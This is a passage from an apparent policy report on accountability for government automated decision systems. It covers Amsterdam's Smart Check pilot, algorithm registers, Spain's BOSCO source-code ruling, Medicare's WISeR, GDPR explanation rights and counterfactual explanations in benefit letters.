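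The correction worked on the old cases. But when the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias came back in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city dropped it after spending more than €500,000.

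Amsterdam set out what it wanted the model to achieve, measured whether it did, and stopped when it did not. The city's defenders see this as the purpose of assessment. Australia's government, by contrast, kept Robodebt going for years after tribunals had begun rejecting its debts.

Smart Check had passed most of what we normally call assessment before it was compared with caseworkers on new applications. The consultants, the readable design, the list of forbidden facts and the bias tests on old data all suggested that it was ready, but the comparison showed that it was not. A correction calculated from past investigations works only if new applicants resemble the people who were investigated, and paperwork cannot establish that. Canada's directive counts a pilot as real use, so a department there must complete its assessment before it has the kind of evidence that mattered most in Amsterdam.

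The pilot also put some applicants through an investigation because a faulty model had picked them, a burden that does not appear in the budget.

The council of welfare recipients had opposed the project before the pilot began. Its members objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects, and doubted that there was enough fraud to justify the effort. The city listened to them but went ahead with the project. A bias test could not have resolved their objections, because they would have opposed an accurate model as well.

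The pilot's failure does not prove the council right. A model could have outperformed the caseworkers, who were already sending innocent people for investigation, so keeping the existing process would also have harmed people. Still, the council asked whether the city needed to predict wrongdoing at all, which should have been the first question. Amsterdam was good at testing its tool but much less interested in whether it should have one. Half a million euros would also have paid for people to help applicants fill in their forms, and many of the errors the city was looking for were probably honest mistakes.

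### Agencies that assess themselves

Under all three sets of rules, the agency that wants the system also writes the assessment. Its officials know the programme best, but they have to keep to a budget and a deadline, and often have to deliver what a minister has announced. In Canada, the department also chooses its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the 2023 directive allows it to use a paid contractor.

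In Bovens's terms, an agency that publishes an assessment has informed the public, but nobody has to question the agency or pass judgement on it. Publication is still very useful. Das and colleagues could criticise the visa system in such detail only because the department had put its answers online. Canada also keeps an online register of its AI systems.

Self-assessment is even weaker when it happens late. An agency that assesses a system after signing the contract can still add a notice or a training course, but replacing or dropping the system would be expensive. Canada's rule that the first assessment comes at the start of design is meant to prevent this, and it works for software that a department builds itself. When a department buys a finished product, however, the vendor may have completed the design years earlier. Article 27 requires the assessment only before first use, which may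 be well after the purchase.

Requiring an outside body to approve a system before an agency can buy it would make sense only for systems that can take away someone's income or liberty. Reviewing every system would be slow, and the body would spend much of its time on harmless software. An easier step is for the agency to write down, before it invites bids, what result would make it abandon the system, such as the software wrongly flagging more people than caseworkers do in a trial. The agency could publish this condition and include it in the contract, so that it can stop without paying for a system it will never use.

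## Telling the public which systems are used and how they work

An impact assessment mostly records what an agency expects a system to do. People outside the agency also need to know that the system exists, what it does with their records and how often it is wrong. An agency can publish some or all of this information, and each part is useful to different people.

| What the agency publishes | Who can use it | What they can do with it |
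|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Anyone it affects | Ask whether it played a part in their case |
| Its purpose, its role in the decision and the official responsible | Claimants, advice workers, journalists, members of parliament | Question the policy, complain to the right person |
| The facts it uses and where they come from | Claimants and their lawyers | Check their own records, notice a forbidden ground such as nationality |
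| Test results, with error rates for different groups | Statisticians, campaigners | Judge how accurate it is and whom it gets wrong |
| The rules or the model's weights | Welfare lawyers, caseworkers | Compare the rules with the law |
| The source code or the trained model | Programmers | Check that the software matches its description |

Publishing more technical material does not make up for leaving out the basics, because a claimant who does not know that a system exists will not look for its code. The code still matters because programmers do not always build what an agency describes. Colorado could have published an accurate summary of its Medicaid rules while its software applied different ones, and only someone with the code could have compared the two directly.

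### What registers list and leave out

Governments usually publish the basic facts in an algorithm register, a public list of the decision systems they use with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to set one up. The Netherlands now has a national register, where ministries, municipalities and other public bodies add their own entries. Britain's central government departments must publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing what a tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and what part staff play. The rule covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly.

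Canada's federal register, released in November 2025, also includes software that is not used on cases involving members of the public. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Each entry describes a system and has fields for its main users, developer, data sources and stage of development. About 44 per cent of the systems were still in development. Listing unfinished systems gives outsiders a chance to object early, a chance they did not get before Canada's immigration department extended its visa software.

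Most of the systems (86 per cent) are for internal use, such as chatbots for staff and tools for legal research. Only 21.4 per cent, or about 88 systems, use personal information, and 24.4 per cent of entries do not specify what data the system uses. People who want to know which systems might affect them have to pick those out from the rest, and they cannot ignore the internal ones, because software that only officials use can still influence whom an official stops. The border agency's SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

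Das and colleagues found that the register's entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a result or recognise a failure, and many do not mention errors at all. One entry, for software that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers, uses the phrase "when certain criteria are met". The researchers think this plays down the mistakes that poor images and new kinds of forgery can cause. The register covers only 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations, and readers cannot tell whether the others use no AI or have not reported it.

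The researchers conclude that registers like this risk turning accountability into a show of compliance. That is a fair criticism of the entries, but the researchers did not study how journalists, lawyers or members of parliament use them. People can still learn from a sparse entry that a system exists. The register would be much more useful if every entry had to include an error rate and information on where to complain.

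A register of AI may also leave out the kind of system that has done the most damage. Robodebt followed fixed rules, and an agency could reasonably say that it was not AI. Australia's Information Commissioner avoided this gap in October 2025 by looking for mentions of any automated decisions on the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to make them. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, only 17 per cent disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they must publish about their work. Another 39 per cent mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and 43 per cent did not mention them. None had published a policy on the subject.

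Four agencies were open about their use of automated decision-making, nine were vague and ten were silent. Some of the silent agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the power to automate decisions does not have to use it. But the public could not tell which of them were automating decisions without disclosing it, even though the Robodebt inquiry had recommended plain-language explanations on agencies' websites more than two years earlier.

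The commissioner recommended that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require each agency to state in its privacy policy which important decisions about people it leaves largely or wholly to software, and what kinds of personal information the software uses. Few people whose benefit has stopped will think to look in a privacy policy, so the list would probably help more of them.

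### BOSCO and the Spanish Supreme Court

In Spain, campaigners went to court to get the source code of BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable people. A public decree sets out the criteria, and nothing in the case suggests that BOSCO is too complex to understand.

Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's code in 2018 and got no reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but let it withhold the code. That year Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing people entitled to the discount and giving no reasons. Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source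 code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio also blamed the complicated application process, so these figures do not show how many people the software wrongly refused.

Civio had found the errors without the code. It still wanted the code so that it could check for other errors, as it explains in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

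The government claimed the program as its intellectual property. Spanish law recognises the state's rights in software that an agency writes itself or acquires from a company, and the lower courts thought this was reason enough to refuse disclosure.

The security argument was more detailed. The Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), reproduces the lower court's summary of a report by the head of the unit that runs BOSCO. The report warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a weakness that nobody else knew about. The ministry's staff would struggle to notice the attack, and the makers of its operating systems and security products would have no fix ready. The attacker could then take the time to read or alter records of people's incomes, disabilities and experience of gender violence, and might reach other databases too. The report also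 warned that somebody could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The government's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was only a tool that contributes to an administrative decision, and that a court can review whether the decision is lawful without seeing the code. This argument has some force, because an applicant who proves that she qualifies should win whatever the code contains. But she has to know what to prove, and BOSCO did not give reasons. Even if a court corrects her case, the program keeps running for everyone else, as happened with Robodebt.

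At the hearing in July 2025, Civio said that if it could not have the whole program, it would accept the part that makes the decision, so that it could compare that code with the legal criteria. In September the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code for the whole program.

According to Civio's account of the ruling, the judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO makes decisions automatically and without giving reasons, instead of advising an official. One mistake in the program could deny thousands of people a benefit, and no independent authority existed to check such software. The judges thought the intellectual property claim was weak because the state owned the program, did not sell it, and never explained how sharing it would cause harm.

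The judges accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but thought that designers can generally foresee them and protect the system. If the possibility of an attack were enough to justify secrecy, no public body would have to release its code. Outsiders can also find weaknesses that the agency has missed, and the judges cited Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example. They also reasoned that releasing BOSCO's rules would not mean releasing the personal data it processes, such as tax records.

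Civio says the ruling applies to any program a public body uses that affects citizens. That seems too broad, because the judges required courts to weigh the risks in each case. The facts here favoured disclosure, since the state owned BOSCO and the program checked people against published criteria. A supplier would have a stronger trade secret claim over a model that chose whom to investigate, and disclosing that model might help people cheat, which was hardly a concern with BOSCO.

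Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. No release has been reported since, and the case files on Civio's website include an analysis of BOSCO's functions but not its code. The delay is not unusual in Spain, where Civio documented 324 cases of central government breaching transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 of regional and local bodies doing so.

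### A prisoner risk tool in Poland

Polish prisons use a program called PSORR to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, a forecast that a prison educator used to make. The program's report may affect decisions on temporary leave and early release. In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice minister for the source code, the factors the program considers, their weights, and the expert opinions behind it. UA.News' *In Poland, refusal to disclose recidivism risk algorithm challenged* reports that the ministry refused and that the foundation challenged the refusal in an administrative court, where the case is pending.

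Tomasz Guminiak, who heads the prison division of a court in Opole, said that the report does not bind judges and that they should treat it critically. He knew of cases in which the program gave a poor forecast for a prisoner whom the head of the prison supported. Monika Gorzonych, a lawyer who works with prisoners, questioned the program's scale, which runs from 20 to 100 per cent. She thinks that some prisoners pose no risk. If the figures are probabilities, the scale also overstates the risk of prisoners who pose some risk but less than 20 per cent.

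Anyone who sees the scale can make that objection. The factors and weights would probably help the foundation more than the code would, because a lawyer could use them to recalculate a client's score and check whether the prison had recorded any facts wrongly. Spanish prisons use a table of risk factors, last updated in 1993, when deciding on temporary leave. Civio has built a public simulator that shows how the table works.

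### What a lawsuit revealed about Medicare's WISeR

In January 2026 Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people, began a six-year pilot called WISeR. Doctors in six states who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments must now ask for approval before giving them. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), the agency that runs Medicare maintains that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

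The agency declined repeated requests from Congress to make the companies' contracts public, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued in March under freedom of information law and had obtained about 1,800 pages by November.

EFF (2026) describes what the first 1,000 or so pages revealed about the programme. Medicare wants the companies to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Another, Innovaccer, warned about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

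The records also showed that Medicare pays the companies for the requests they refuse, unless the patient wins an appeal, and that a poor quality score cuts the payment rate by only 5 to 10 per cent. According to the newsletter, a company receives up to 25 per cent of the savings. At the maximum share, a company could earn $500 by refusing a $2,000 procedure, and at least $450 even with a poor quality score. Medicare's actuary had warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The payment terms were in the contracts, so even a programmer with the full source code might never have learned this.

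EFF still knows little about the AI itself, including what data the companies trained it on. It is also unclear how many of the refusals were right. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes research which found that use of the treatments fell by about 20 per cent compared with other states. The researchers could not tell whether the treatment patients missed was wasteful or needed. To find out, Medicare could ask independent doctors to re-examine a sample of refusals and publish the results, which would be more informative to patients than the code.

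### What an agency may reasonably keep secret

Agencies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. In *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, the philosopher Paul de Laat starts from the position that everything about a machine-learning model should be public, then tests it against objections. The privacy objection is the easiest to accept. A model's training data may consist of thousands of people's files, and if an agency published those files, companies could collect and resell them. De Laat would therefore show the data only to oversight bodies, while letting people inspect their own entries.

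The risk of gaming depends on what the system measures. If a website ranks hotels on cleanliness and publishes that fact, owners will clean their rooms, which is what guests want. But a predictive model often relies on facts that are only correlated with what it is meant to detect. De Laat's example is a tax authority whose model treats large charitable donations as a warning sign. A tax evader who learns this can stop donating and keep evading tax.

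The argument that people will game a system if they know how it works is weak for most eligibility rules. If people learn that a benefit is only for low-income households, they can exploit this only by reducing their income or lying about it, and an agency can check for lies.

The case for secrecy is stronger for software that selects claims for checking, such as the model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing on Universal Credit. In November 2026 the department said that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Suppose the model looks for several claims paid into one bank account. If the department published that criterion, organised fraudsters would know to open more accounts. By the department's count, reviews of Universal Credit claims have already saved £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK, and staff decide every claim that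 the model selects.

But this justifies secrecy only about facts that people can easily change. Claimants cannot change their age to avoid a review. The Administrative Fairness Lab said the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK. The department could disclose whether the new model uses age, disability or nationality, and how often it wrongly selects people from each group, without helping fraudsters much.

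De Laat sees a different danger in disclosing such criteria. If the public learns that a model treats an ethnic group as suspicious, everyone in that group may be stigmatised, so de Laat suggests keeping the model secret as one way to avoid this. The Dutch childcare case is a strong argument against that solution. The tax authority's model used nationality unlawfully for years, and keeping this secret did not help the parents affected.

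To protect trade secrets, de Laat proposes that companies show their algorithms to oversight boards sworn to confidentiality but not to the public. European data protection law similarly allows a company to disclose a trade secret to a court in confidence. De Laat's compromise is realistic for software that agencies already use, but it may concede too much for future purchases, because a public body can make disclosure a condition of the contract and buy from another supplier if the first refuses.

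De Laat concludes that only oversight bodies should normally see everything, and that people should get a full explanation of decisions about themselves. The weakness of confidential access is that it depends so much on the inspector. Robodebt, for example, carried on after Australia's acting ombudsman had examined its rules. Publication lets people with other kinds of knowledge, such as welfare lawyers and seasonal workers, look for faults.

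The British department could publish the types of data its model uses, the number of people it selects and the error rates for each group, and give the full criteria to an outside auditor who is free to publish conclusions. It could also publish criteria some time after it stops using them, when they would be much less useful to someone trying to cheat.

### Seeing a system and holding someone responsible

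The communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016) that people can see inside a system and still be unable to hold anyone responsible for it. Disclosure is often an attempt to shame those in power into acting, which works only if public exposure can hurt them. It can also leave individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it. An organisation can hide important information by releasing so much that nobody finds it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining how the software, people and institutions in a system work together, instead of only looking inside the software.

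People who looked only at WISeR's software, for example, would miss its payment terms. The pilot also supports the point about power. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or for plans to correct their failings, which it could do because it had hired them. EFF later made the problems public, but it cannot cancel a contract or approve a treatment. A patient who reads all 1,800 pages may learn a lot about the company that refused her injection but not why it refused.

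## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Someone whose benefit has stopped usually has a few weeks to decide whether to appeal, correct a record, apply again or give up. To choose sensibly, she needs to know which data about her the agency used, how those data affected the result, what would have changed it, and how to object.

A person affected by a decision may need to know only what the agency recorded if the data are wrong, as they were for Bismillah Bee. If the data are right, the agency may still have miscalculated, as Australia's did when Robodebt averaged a year's income. If the agency made no mistake, she may want to know what she could change before applying again. This information won't help her if the agency writes to an online account she no longer opens, as Michigan's unemployment agency did.

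American courts derive the duty to give reasons from the general principle of due process, as in *Goldberg*. The European Union has rules specifically for automated decisions, and its courts have had to work out what an explanation must contain.

### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds public bodies as well as companies, though police forces follow a separate law when they investigate crime. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping somebody's housing benefit would have such an effect. An organisation can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

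A public agency usually relies on a law that authorises the decision, which can leave claimants less protected than a company's customers. When a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees its customers at least the right to involve a human, give their side and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people, so a claimant's safeguards depend on her country's law.

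Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If it makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. A claimant in the EU could use the two articles like this:

1. Ask whether software made the decision alone. If an official had a real say, Article 22 may not apply, and lawyers often disagree about what counts as a real say.
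2. Ask for a copy of the data. This right does not depend on how the agency made the decision.
3. Ask for the logic, meaning how the agency got from those data to the result.
4. Use the answers to object, either under Article 22 or under the law that authorised the decision.

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation

Neither article uses the word "explanation", and scholars argued for years about whether a right to one existed. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the best-known case that it did not. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and that recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the word in the binding text, but negotiators dropped it.

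They also compared Article 15 with Articles 13 and 14, which require organisations to provide the same "meaningful information", without being asked, around the time they obtain someone's data. There is usually no decision to explain then, so the phrase can only mean a general account of how the system works. If it means the same in Article 15, a refused applicant can learn how the system treats people in general but not why it refused her.

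Critics such as Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps the person who receives it, and that someone who does not know why a decision went against her cannot use her right to contest it. Wachter and her colleagues had the better argument about how the text was drafted, but the EU's highest court eventually reasoned much as the critics had.

### The SCHUFA ruling

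The court first had to settle who owes the explanation when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

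In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, organisations could avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another make the decision.

The same reasoning should apply to a public agency that buys scores from a company, or to a ministry that calculates them for local offices. An official's signature would not by itself remove the duty to explain the decision. But the test depends on how much weight officials give the score, which claimants can rarely see. It is also unclear how the test applies to a score that only selects files for checking, like the one the Dutch tax authority used for childcare benefit, because staff then look for other grounds for the decision.

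### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The dispute over explanations reached the court after an Austrian phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019.

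The agency had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", which did not help her understand her score. The score it disclosed also suggested that her credit was very good, so it could not have been the assessment that led to the refusal. The agency told her nothing more after the 2019 judgment. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, still decided that the agency had done enough, so CK had to sue again.

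The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

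In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how an automated decision is made and its result. The court found this right in Article 15 of the GDPR, using recital 71 to interpret it. It reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

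An organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment that led to the refusal. The person must be able to understand which of her data it used and, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

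Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The judges ruled out this blanket exclusion. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

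CK will often be unable to check an explanation that is short enough for her to understand. A false explanation in plain language may look as good as a true one, and only somebody with the formula can tell which is true. The ruling provides a way to get the formula to a court, but CK had already won once in 2019 and was still arguing about what she should receive more than five years later. Even then, the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide her case.

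The agency's method could also be written down as a formula, so the obstacle to explaining it was secrecy. An organisation with an inscrutable model may not know what principles the model "actually applied", and the methods for finding out often give conflicting results. The judges said that complexity is no excuse, but not what such an organisation should do. A cautious agency would take that as a legal reason to choose a model people can understand.

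### Article 86 and the proposals to change Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Someone can ask an organisation to explain the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It also depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027.

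Some decisions may still fall outside both laws. For example, a benefits agency might use software that follows rules written by people, and have an official consider each result before approving it. The decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. The software probably does not count as AI, in which case Article 86 does not apply either. Many of the systems that agencies have used for decades would fit this description. The claimant could still ask for her data, but would otherwise depend on her country's ordinary law about giving reasons.

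The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would describe when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

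National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been less keen on the redesign. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the redesign seemed to have disappeared from an early Council text. The Council's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right but kept the Commission's point about contracts. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's position is due in February. Negotiations will follow, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

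The contract rule matters more to workers than to benefit claimants. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a European Trade Union Institute study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposals to past cases. In one case, Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. A Dutch court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. Under the proposed rule, Uber could argue more easily that automating these decisions was necessary for its contracts with the drivers.

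Public agencies rarely rely on contracts, so the proposed limits on access requests could affect claimants more. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec warn that an organisation could refuse someone's request for her data because she wants evidence for a dispute. The Council's May draft is narrower and would require the organisation to show abusive intent. But its examples of abuse include requests intended to burden public authorities, and an agency might say this about hundreds of requests that follow a faulty batch of decisions.

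### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change, which is what the judges suggested for CK. Suppose a city lends money for urgent household repairs, and approves applicants who score at least 35 points:

$$\text{score} = 30 + \frac{\text{monthly income in hundreds of euros}}{2} - 15 \times \text{missed payments}$$

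An applicant with a monthly income of €1,800 and one missed payment scores 30 + 9 − 15 = 24, so the city refuses her. She would have qualified with a score of 39 if she had not missed the payment, or with an income of €4,000 a month despite missing it. She would not learn either of these facts from Shapley values.

Both explanations are true, but she will probably give up if she hears only that she needs €4,000. If she hears about the missed payment, she may check it and find that she did pay.

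The agency or its supplier usually makes this choice, often without realising it. With a complex model, software finds counterfactuals by trying altered versions of the application until some succeed, and then reports the one closest to the original. This works without opening up the model, but somebody has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in missed payments. One common method divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that fact:

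$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{change in income}}{\text{typical difference in income}} + \frac{\text{change in missed payments}}{\text{typical difference in missed payments}}$$

Suppose applicants typically differ by €500 in income and by one missed payment. Earning €2,200 more is then a distance of 4.4 and removing the missed payment is a distance of 1, so the software reports the missed payment. If incomes typically differ by €2,500, earning €2,200 more is a distance of 0.88, so the software reports that the same woman needs a higher income.

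The city could avoid this by reporting both, starting with the fact that she is most likely to be able to dispute. A letter that told her everything she needed could still be short:

> We refused your application because you scored 24 points and needed 35. We counted your income as €1,800 a month, and we have a record of one missed payment, to the water company in March. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 39 and qualified. You would also have qualified if your income had been €4,000 a month. If you did make the payment, you can send us proof by 30 June and we will decide again. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision, even if our records are correct.

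A counterfactual can go out of date. If the city changes its formula before she applies again, she could do exactly what the letter suggested and still be refused. An agency that gives this kind of advice should say how long it will honour the advice.

### Pamuk's objection

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that counterfactuals both give people power and take it away. Her example is a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving to a new home. Knowing this makes a parent more able to get her child back. But she has to take the instruction on authority because she cannot see why it would work, and with her child at stake she has little choice but to follow it. The state therefore gains power over her private life through a model she cannot question.

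A caseworker can set conditions too, but Pamuk thinks software makes the problem worse. A parent can argue with a caseworker, and the caseworker's conditions are more likely to make sense to her. When parents do what the model recommends, they also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the model harder to reform.

Pamuk also objects that counterfactuals leave the rule unquestioned and suggest that the applicant is at fault. In the city's formula, one missed payment cancels out €3,000 of monthly income. Many people would think that absurdly harsh, but neither explanation to the applicant mentions this weighting. The problem is more troubling in visa decisions. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and about 1,400 visa revocations were reported in the first six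 weeks. An accurate counterfactual would tell a student which posts led to her losing her visa, and other students would learn to avoid saying similar things.

Pamuk would require governments to justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, and to judge it by standards chosen through politics. She doesn't propose publishing the technical details, because she expects that to make the public depend on AI experts, many of them from private companies, who could explain a model or obscure it.

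No letter to a single claimant could do that, so Pamuk is right that counterfactuals are not enough for democratic accountability. But her worry about dependence applies much less when the counterfactual identifies a mistake in a record. Telling Bee that she would qualify if she did not own a car would not have made her change how she lived.

Letting people choose their own counterfactuals would reduce the dependence further. The city could put its formula in an online calculator, like the simulator Civio built for Spanish prison leave. Anyone experimenting with it would soon find that an applicant needs €1,000 a month with no missed payments, €4,000 with one and €7,000 with two, and could take those figures to a councillor. A calculator would not suit a system for detecting fraud.

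### Letters to veterans' families

American law is unusually specific about what the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must include when it notifies someone of a decision on benefits. The notice must:

- identify the questions that the VA decided
- summarise the evidence and the relevant law
- list the findings in the claimant's favour
- say which requirements she did not meet, if the VA refused the claim
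- explain how she can get the evidence
- say, where relevant, what she would have to satisfy to get the benefit or a higher rate

The last item is a kind of counterfactual, but it comes from the law instead of a model.

The VA's software often failed to produce such a notice. Since 2020 it has granted some claims from the families of veterans whose deaths were connected with their military service. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules, and writes the decision and the letter. It passes claims it cannot grant to staff. In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) examined a sample of 160 grants and estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions or letters in one year had a legal or procedural fault.

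Most of the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even though the software may have relied on other documents, such as proof of marriage. At least 7,000 decisions left out the findings in the family's favour. The letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it usually referred readers to a generic attachment about the legal criteria.

WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) overstates the problem in its headline. These families got their benefit, and the evidence supported most of the grants. The missing findings could still matter later, because officials who reconsider a claim must normally accept earlier findings. A widow whose benefit comes under review would want written confirmation that the VA had already accepted her marriage and the cause of her husband's death.

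Fuller letters might also have exposed some of the wrong grants. The inspector general estimated that at least 190 decisions led to improper payments totaling at least $2.7 million. In one case, the software paid a family $22,692 because the veteran had service-related hypertension, although he had died of pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. A letter explaining this reasoning would have made the mistake easier to notice, though the family would have had little reason to report it.

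An analyst had told the VA in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate, and staff closed the report that month without fixing the problem. Their later quality checks focused on whether the software had granted the right claims and did not cover everything the law requires in a letter. In March 2025, after hearing early findings from its inspector general (VA OIG), the VA changed its manual so that no survivors' claim required a long explanation. VA OIG accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the software cannot identify the cases that need a longer one. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that, according to a VA spokesperson, the department was on track to carry out the recommendations later that year.

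Claire Hillan Sosa, a lawyer who handles disability claims, told WHQR that a refusal without the required content is not final, so the claim remains open. If she is right, a family could ask for a proper decision years later and keep its original claim date. That would give the VA a strong reason to check its letters before sending them.

### Checking explanations by machine

Software could do some of this checking. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a program to check Californian counties' food assistance notices. A language model turns the state's written rules into logical statements, each linked to the rule it came from. The program then puts the county's explanation and the facts of the case into the same form. A solver, software that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it identifies the smallest group of statements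 that conflict and the legal provisions behind them.

Suppose a county refuses an applicant because she is a student, but her file shows that she works 25 hours a week. The programme excludes many students but makes an exception for those who work at least 20 hours a week. The explanation, the file and the rule are inconsistent, so the software would flag the notice and cite the exception, which the applicant might not have known about.

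A failed check means the explanation does not justify the decision, but the county may have had another good reason it did not give. Passing the check does not prove the decision was right either. "You own a car" would have passed in Telangana, because the rule excluded car owners and the state's records showed a car. The language model could also mistranslate a rule, and the program would then give wrong results for every notice that depended on it, much as Colorado's software repeated its programmers' mistakes. A welfare lawyer would need to check the translated rules before anyone relied on them.

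Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not have the original case files, so they tested the program on explanations they reconstructed from published appeal decisions. An agency could run it on its own drafts and stop a faulty notice before sending it. Simpler software would have been enough for the VA's letters, but it would still have had to check their content. A program that only looked for a findings section would have approved the letters because they had the right heading.

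## Giving human reviewers the power and means to disagree

Public bodies often promise that a member of staff will check the software's result before anyone acts on it, or will review it if the claimant objects. Either promise is useful only if that person can reach a different answer. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question and overturn a system's output, but an agency can easily appoint a reviewer without enabling them to do these things.

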